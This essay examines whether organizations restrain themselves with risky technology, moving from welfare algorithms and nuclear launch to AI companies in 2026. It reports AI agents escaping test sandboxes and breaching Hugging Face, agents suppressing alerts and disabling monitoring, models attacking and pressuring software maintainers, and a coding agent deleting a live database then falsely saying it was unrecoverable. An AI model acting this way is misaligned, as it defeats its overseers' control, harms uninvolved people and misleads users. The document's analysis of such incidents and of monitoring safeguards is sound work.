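Valery Yarynich, a Soviet missile officer who visited the bunkers in the early 1980s, later had grave doubts about the systems he had worked on. According to West Hawaii Today (2012), he thought it stupid to keep Perimeter secret, since it could deter only an enemy who knew about it. The secrecy also kept outsiders from judging how much control the officers had.

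Nuclear launch is an unusually favorable case for the restraint view because leaders have selfish reasons not to give the decision away. A mistaken launch could kill them, and a machine that can start a war without them takes away some of their power, while a welfare minister faces neither danger.

### Valuable technologies that nobody pursued

The research group AI Impacts has looked for people who held back from a profitable technology because it might harm others. *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* compares the three cases the group has studied.

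One case is geoengineering, which could cool the planet by scattering particles in the upper atmosphere. AI Impacts estimates that it could bring $1 trillion to $10 trillion in benefits a year for $1 billion to $10 billion, but opposition from climate scientists and activists has prevented even small experiments. Another is nuclear power, which many countries have restricted, some at a cost of tens of billions of dollars a year. A third is "challenge trials" of covid vaccines, in which volunteers are deliberately infected. These trials might have made vaccines available more than a month earlier, but nobody ran one until regulators had approved several vaccines.

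People held back from geoengineering before any harm had occurred. Opponents of nuclear power often cite the Fukushima accident, and opponents of challenge trials cite the Tuskegee study, in which US researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated. AI Impacts is unsure how much these events caused the opposition and how much they just gave it memorable arguments.

Regulators and ethics boards may be so cautious because they get blamed for approving something harmful but get little credit for approving something useful, and nobody holds them responsible for what they block. The Dutch tax office had almost the opposite incentive, because it had to show that its fraud searches paid for themselves.

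AI Impacts is most unsure whether anyone had a strong incentive to proceed. Earlier vaccines would mostly have benefited the public, and the companies might not have earned much more. A trading firm or a welfare department keeps a much larger share of the gains from automation. The cases also show that a society can hold back a technology, but not that organizations that want to use it will restrain themselves unprompted. The restraint was not always wise, either. AI Impacts' comparison describes public support for current nuclear safety rules as gravely mistaken.

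Known cases of technological restraint are no more representative than a list of scandals. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* describes searching for possible examples and picking a promising one. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists further candidates that the organization has not investigated, such as airships and the genetic engineering of humans. A long list of this kind would show that restraint is possible, but not how common it is.

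### Attempts to count every system

Calculating a failure rate requires a count of all the systems that could have failed. Waymo's crash rate is informative because the company's total mileage is known. No government has an equally complete count of its automated decisions.

Public registers are the most direct attempt to list the systems in use. The Dutch government's algorithm register includes an entry for Smart Check that describes its data and how an employee would check whatever it flagged. Amsterdam, Helsinki and New York have also published registers, and the EU's AI Act provides for a database of high-risk systems. Registers show that a system exists and how its owner describes it, but agencies may leave systems out, simple programs like Robodebt may not qualify as AI, and nobody can calculate a failure rate from descriptions alone.

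Audits can go further, because auditors examine how an agency runs a system. In 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit checked nine algorithms used by Dutch public bodies and found that only three met all its basic requirements. Two years later, 70 government organizations reported 433 AI systems to the court. About 5% of these were in the public register, and the organizations had not assessed the risks of more than half of the systems in use. This suggests that missing safeguards are common in at least one government. But a missing risk assessment does not mean that a system failed, many of the systems had little authority, and the 2024 figures rely on what the organizations reported about themselves.

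In Britain even the number of councils with such systems is uncertain. In 2019, 140 of 408 councils (34%) had bought the software, according to The Guardian's *One in three councils using algorithms to make welfare decisions*. A year later the newspaper found that 100 of 229 councils (44%) had used automated decision programs at some point, according to the law firm Burges Salmon, but the two surveys covered somewhat different things.

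The UK's data protection regulator took the rarer approach of examining councils it had not chosen because of a scandal. Bonner (2023), in *Addressing concerns on the use of AI by local authorities*, reports that the regulator consulted 11 councils, chosen to represent different regions and the largest benefit workloads. It found no evidence that algorithms had harmed claimants, and understood that people were meaningfully involved before any final decision.

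This is evidence for the restraint view, but the sample is small. If 5% of councils had a harmful system, a random sample of 11 would miss all of them 57% of the time. The regulator also relied partly on what suppliers told it. Its finding is hard to reconcile with North Tyneside's delayed claims, unless the regulator looked only at systems still in use or did not count late payment as harm.

Incident databases collect failures without counting the systems that worked. The AI Incident Database depends heavily on press reports, so a rise in entries could reflect more failures, wider use of AI or more press interest. A famous company's mistake is also more likely to appear than a small town's.

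Court records are more reliable about what happened in each case, but they cover even fewer failures. Stewart's collection, which covers 19 countries, may miss confidential arbitrations, informal settlements with regulators and cases in languages other than English. People won 85% of the resolved cases, but few people sue when they expect to lose, so this figure doesn't measure how often algorithmic decisions are wrong. Only 7% of the cases were mainly about a failure to explain a decision. Stewart warns that this problem may be much more common, because people who don't know why a decision went against them may never go to court.

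### Failures that stay hidden

People can't complain about a system they have never heard of. Local Government Lawyer's *Campaign group calls for public register of algorithms used by councils* reports a claim by the campaign group Big Brother Watch that councils secretly gave fraud risk scores to 540,000 people who applied for help with housing costs or council tax. An applicant whose payment came late because of a high score would probably have blamed ordinary bureaucracy.

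Sometimes an organization doesn't know whether its own system is failing because it hasn't checked. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to check whether its welfare fraud model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups. France's social security agency, CNAF, said it had never audited its own model for bias. Both could truthfully have said that they knew of no discrimination. Outsiders learned how Rotterdam's model worked partly because officials accidentally sent reporters key information, as Feathers (2023) explains in *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms*.

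Companies can hide failures more easily than public agencies can, because they usually don't have to answer freedom of information requests. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) observes that organizations rarely share internal audit results with outsiders.

Hidden failures make recklessness look rarer than it is, while the attention paid to scandals makes it look more common. Nobody has measured either effect well enough to say which is larger, and both vary by field. Airliner crashes are hard to hide, so the record of fatal failures in aviation is probably close to complete. Wrong decisions about benefits, jobs and loans are much easier to miss, so the known cases are more likely to understate the number of failures.

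### When one reckless organization is enough

For some dangers, the average organization matters less than the most careless one. Suppose 20 organizations each have a 5% chance of deploying a dangerous system recklessly, and their decisions are independent. The chance that all of them hold back is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 64%. For this to fall to 5%, each organization would have to reduce its chance to about 0.26%, or one in 390.

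This is a reason for concern if one failure could harm everyone. AI Impacts notes that the risks of most past technologies grew with the amount people built, so two nuclear plants create about twice the waste problem of one. A single powerful AI system might instead threaten the whole world, in which case norms and regulations as effective as those that held back nuclear power would not be enough.

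The calculation matters much less when each organization harms only its own clients. If 20 councils of equal size each have a 5% chance of being reckless, on average one council is reckless and 5% of claimants are exposed. For harms like these, the frequency of recklessness is the right thing to measure, and better registers and audits would help.

The 64% figure also depends on the organizations deciding independently. If all 20 bought the same software and trusted the same assurances, they might all make the same choice. In the extreme case, where they always do, the chance of any reckless deployment falls back to 5%, but if it happens, all 20 deploy recklessly at once. A shared regulator can lower every organization's chance of reckless deployment, provided none can escape it by moving, as Uber did.

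A reckless deployment need not end in disaster if other people can stop the system in time. In 2010, an automatic trading pause interrupted the fall in E-mini futures within seconds, although the exchange did not control the program that was selling. A nuclear missile cannot be paused after launch, so the safeguards have to work before anyone orders the launch.

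## Whether AI companies and their customers act differently

The maker of the Therac-25 told hospitals that its machine could not have burned their patients, and Knight Capital's managers seem never to have imagined that their order software could ruin the firm. The leaders of several AI companies say publicly that what they are building could cause a catastrophe. Companies whose leaders believe this might be far more careful than the organizations in the older cases, and by late 2026 they had made enough costly decisions for outsiders to start checking whether they are.

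### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, provides the clearest recent example of restraint. On 30 November 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text. Anthropic wanted the time to protect the model against theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how well its behavior matches what people intend. In a passage reproduced in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Amodei says that no incident prompted the delay.

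*Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Amodei also disclosed two delays to finished models. Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models, the most capable kind, because its filters against misuse were not yet good enough for them. It had also limited its own staff's use of one model while it improved monitoring. According to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026), the company was moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety and security.

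The pause on general release fits the testing version of the restraint view well. Anthropic checked a safeguard, found it inadequate for a more capable product, and held the product back at some cost to its business.

The effect of the training delay is harder to estimate. Amodei calls the six-week delay very substantial because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company with a three-month lead would give up almost half of it. But Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates for the AI Futures Project that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because Anthropic's other research continues. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

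Anthropic is also experimenting with a 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier model to help build better ones. Lifland estimates that if the company kept this up throughout the period of fastest progress, AI would take over all AI research about two weeks later than otherwise. A wait of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei wants the law to require, would add about two months.

These estimates measure only lost time. Six weeks of work on security could make theft less likely even if the delay barely changes when dangerous AI arrives. But outsiders can't easily confirm the delay. A reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that someone would probably blow the whistle if the company were using the announcement to mislead people.

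Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement, Nolan writes. Less than two weeks earlier, the company had raised $81 billion in the largest initial share offering on record, according to Ortutay (2026) in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. One morning's share price is weak evidence against the idea that a listed company can never afford to slow down.

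### What safety frameworks require

Anthropic had already restricted a model in April 2026, when it offered Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organizations. The model was unusually good at finding flaws in software, and the restriction was meant to let these organizations repair their systems before attackers had similar tools. A restricted release limits how many people can misuse a model, but not what the model does for those who still have access, including the company's own staff.

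Most leading AI companies have published safety frameworks. These typically list dangerous abilities to test for, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and the safeguards the company will add before it releases a model with those abilities. The company usually writes the framework, decides whether a model is dangerous enough to need the safeguards, and can revise the framework.

Since January 2026, California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, has required large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. But the law doesn't set the level of safety a framework must achieve, so a company can comply with a weak one, much as Boeing may have complied with the certification rules for the 737 MAX.

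### What OpenAI's agents could do, and who was watching

OpenAI had already published a framework when its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The break-in led Kapoor and Narayanan to admit they had been too confident. OpenAI gives its account in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

OpenAI was testing how well several models could attack software. The agents were supposed to work alone on isolated virtual computers without internet access, although they could install software through a shared internal service. To measure what the models could do, OpenAI left off many of the protections it uses in its products, and the agents got around the controls that remained.

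Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research investigated the attack at OpenAI's offices. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Many had been given tasks that were unintentionally impossible. The agents attacked mainly to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked, because they believed it would reject answers obtained by cheating. The scorer did not check for cheating, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

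The most important missing safeguard was software that reads a model's written reasoning and flags misconduct. OpenAI already used it to monitor most of its internal coding agents, but not these tests. OpenAI estimates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The company also found that the instructions and controls used in ChatGPT can make a model more than 100 times less likely to compromise computer systems during this test. Knight Capital had similarly built automatic shutoffs for some of its trading strategies but not for the software that nearly destroyed it.

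OpenAI also had warnings. In late May one of its teams saw an agent using an unauthorized message board and agents reaching the internet. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the shared software service. Staff closed a known security hole, rebuilt the service and resumed the tests, but by 8 July the agents had regained internet access and a way to communicate. The people who handled the crash didn't know about the message board. OpenAI began stopping the tests only on 19 July, after a security alert. Hugging Face had publicly disclosed an intrusion three days earlier.

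These events fit the knowledge version of the restraint view only in a narrow sense. The leaders who let the tests resume did not understand the danger, but others in the company had seen an important part of it. The events are stronger evidence against the correction version, because staff repaired the service without addressing the agents' behavior, and the attack on Hugging Face came after the repair.

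OpenAI did much more afterwards. It paused one kind of training for its latest models intended for release, and in late August its largest planned run was still on hold. It now requires monitoring for all training and tests in which its more capable models use tools. When a severe alert comes in, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. These changes slow OpenAI's work, and the last one resembles an exchange's automatic trading halt because staff don't have to find the cause before pausing.

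No independent party has confirmed that the changes work. The outside investigation did not cover OpenAI's response, and the company could remove non-public information from the published findings. Wijk and colleagues say that, apart from omissions noted in their report, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

### California's lawsuit and the wider pattern

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that the company knowingly developed advanced models without the necessary safeguards and misled the public about safety (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (Xinhua, 2026) reports another allegation, that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing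 but publicly disclosed only 27.

If this is true, the Hugging Face attack was one of many failures, and the public knew about only a third of them. No court has ruled on the allegations yet. Bonta wants the court to order changes, make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged violations, and make each of two defendants pay $2,500 per violation. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by both defendants, the penalty would be only $400,000, though it could count differently, for example by the number of people misled. The ordered changes and any surrender of profits would probably matter far more to OpenAI than the penalty.

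OpenAI replied that the lawsuit seems to single it out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. That may be a fair complaint about the lawsuit, but it counts against the restraint view. Johnson writes that models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies also escaped from internal testing environments that summer. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies.

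The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests for these dangers, had a failure of its own. In July 2026 it tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access and with the model's cybersecurity safeguards switched off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute describes the episode in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) and says no harm resulted. When the institute replayed the scenario, telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not reduce how often it attacked.

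The institute doesn't sell AI models, so competition for customers cannot explain why it left internet access on. Like OpenAI, it used a test to measure danger but did not do enough to limit the danger of the test itself. Narayanan and Kapoor's version of the restraint view relies on testing a system before giving it authority, but an agent with internet access already has considerable authority during testing.

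### Models that only the company uses

Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, had warned about unreleased models more than a year before the Hugging Face attack. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) wrote that governance of how AI companies use their most advanced systems internally "appears absent". They expected internal use to grow because a company can use its best model for AI research, where skilled labor is scarcest. The leading company could then extend its lead, and might keep its best models to itself.

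Stix and colleagues' report was more an argument about incentives than an audit. They acknowledged that little was publicly known about what companies did internally, and that no public evidence showed whether companies used these models with little scrutiny. The Hugging Face incident provided some evidence. OpenAI had never intended to release the model mainly responsible, so customers and regulators who examined only released products would not have seen it.

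Stix and colleagues point out that regulators of biological agents, new chemicals and pesticides restrict who may handle a substance and require risk assessments before anyone sells it. They recommended that AI companies test models for covert pursuit of the wrong goals before using them internally, limit which staff can use a model, and set up a board to supervise these decisions. Anthropic has taken steps in this direction by temporarily limiting its own staff's use of a model and deciding to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's.

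Companies still differ widely in how they analyze the danger. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* examines whether companies have considered that a few agents might develop harmful goals during use and pass them on to others. Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos addressed this possibility reasonably well. Meta's report on a recent model assessed the overall risk of losing control but didn't discuss this route. Google DeepMind's document on Gemini 3.1 and xAI's on Grok 4.1 had no substantive analysis of losing control. A company may do more than it publishes, but outsiders can't take unpublished tests into account.

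AI companies already use AI extensively in their own work. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay from June 2026, Amodei writes that AI models had come to write most of the code at the leading AI companies, although four years earlier they could barely write a coherent line. The organizations that know most about these systems' weaknesses have therefore been among the fastest to rely on them. These companies may also have difficulty monitoring their agents. According to Boone, Bonta's lawsuit cites OpenAI's disclosure that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

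### Anthropic's refusal to the Pentagon

An AI company can also show restraint by refusing to let a customer use its product in ways the company considers unsafe. Anthropic did this in 2026 with the US Department of Defense, which the government now calls the Department of War.

Anthropic had relaxed its usual terms for national security work, but its contracts still prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" or "mass surveillance of Americans". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) draws this timeline from a court opinion. In January 2026 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, directed that the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use". On 24 February he gave Amodei three days to accept a similar term, and Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared the use of Claude in the department's systems a supply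 chain risk, and on 6 March the department ordered Claude removed within 180 days.

Anthropic argued that AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that mass domestic surveillance violates fundamental rights, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The government ended a contract that Open Magazine's *The Claude War* values at $200 million. President Trump also banned Anthropic across the government, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it. Anthropic says the blacklisting has cost it billions of dollars in lost business.

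The courts have split. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. She struck down one of two designations and blocked Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation, which rests on a different law. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably grant the request.

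Even a complete victory for Anthropic would not make the Pentagon accept its limits. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that Lin's ruling leaves the military free to reject Anthropic's terms and choose another supplier. If that supplier agrees to any lawful use, only the law and the Pentagon's own policy would limit autonomous weapons, and the policy doesn't require a person to approve every target. Anthropic's limit may not have been very broad, since it would not obviously cover a system like Maven, where a person approves the targets.

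The refusal still had value because it forced the Pentagon to replace a product it was using and turned a contract term into a public question that courts had to consider. If every capable builder had the same limits, the military would have to accept them or develop its own models. But after watching Anthropic lose billions as punishment, a smaller company might decide not to ask for limits at all.

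The appeals court majority also treated Anthropic's restrictions as a danger, worrying that "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" could make military operations fail. A commander in the middle of an operation could reasonably share this concern. A customer can therefore see a builder's safeguard as a defect and may look for a product without it.

### How much authority users give their agents

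Ordinary customers make smaller decisions of the same kind whenever they choose what an agent may do without asking. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) reports that new users of the company's programming agent, Claude Code, let it carry out every action without approval in about 20% of sessions. Experienced users did so in more than 40%.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have switched from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something looked wrong, which is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. Approving each step is less practical, because someone who approves 300 small steps a day at ten seconds each spends 50 minutes on it and will probably stop reading them carefully.

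The figures would look the same if people were becoming complacent after a long run of harmless results, as NASA did. The data can't show which explanation is right, because an interruption may come before or after the damage. People who distrust the agent may also stop using it, which would leave more trusting people among the experienced users. Whatever the explanation, interrupting is a poor safeguard against an action that takes a second and can't be undone.

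Some agents have already damaged live systems. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, reported that a coding agent from the company Replit had deleted his live database, although he had told it to make no changes. The agent also wrongly told him the data could not be restored. Replit's chief executive apologized and said the company would automatically keep live databases separate from those used for development.

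The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that Amazon's coding agent Kiro had interrupted one of the company's cloud services for 13 hours in December 2025, after engineers let it make changes and it deleted and rebuilt part of the system. Amazon blamed user error, saying an engineer had broader access than expected, and said it had since begun requiring a second person to review access to live systems.

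Amazon's explanation may be correct, but it still means the deployer failed to show restraint. In both cases the agent had more access than its task required, which ordinary computer security would have prevented. The damage was limited and the companies added the missing safeguard soon afterwards, so the correction version of the restraint view fits these cases fairly well.

An agent can also harm people who never agreed to use it, while the person who set it up benefits from its independence. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent running on OpenClaw, software that gives AI models broad permissions for personal use. After a volunteer who maintained a popular programming library rejected the agent's proposed code, the agent published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind.

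### Where the comparison with older cases breaks down

The Therac-25 did one job, so its maker, AECL, could have listed the dangerous combinations of beam and turntable. The builder of a general-purpose model can't list all its uses, and customers may assume the builder has tested the model for theirs. One weakness in a model can also affect thousands of organizations at once. AECL had to send hospitals instructions and wait for repairs, but a company that runs a model on its own computers can change or withdraw it for everyone in hours. It can't do this with copies that people have downloaded.

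Adoption has also been faster than Narayanan and Kapoor predicted from older uses of AI, at least in programming. This leaves less time between the first warning and widespread use, but it may make early failures more visible.

The builders' public warnings make it harder for them to plead ignorance later. They also make some kinds of restraint possible, because a company that has described a danger can hire people to work on it and explain a delay to investors. But someone who believes the warnings may still decide to continue. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post argues, for example, that stopping alone would be a bad bet for a company that expects an 80% chance of a good outcome if it builds the most powerful AI and a 60% chance if a rival does.

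The arithmetic is sound, but every company can apply it to itself. If two rivals each trust themselves more than the other, both will continue, and at least one is wrong about being safer. Each also has a financial reason to believe it is the careful one. AECL and Boeing trusted their own analyses too much, and a company that sincerely fears a technology can still make the same mistake about its own work.

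Amodei argues that a leading AI company can raise standards by example, and rejects the idea that Anthropic is racing to build safe AI before someone else builds an unsafe kind. He says the example works because skilled people want to work for responsible employers. When candidates choose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. The welfare agencies faced no such pressure, because their clients could not leave and their staff had little bargaining power. But the evidence for this effect is mostly Amodei's own experience, and he accepts that commercial competition also pushes companies to lower their standards.

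Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants the law to let the government stop companies from releasing a dangerous model, training it, or using it internally. Anthropic has made several costly choices without such a law, but he does not think the industry should depend on companies making such choices voluntarily.
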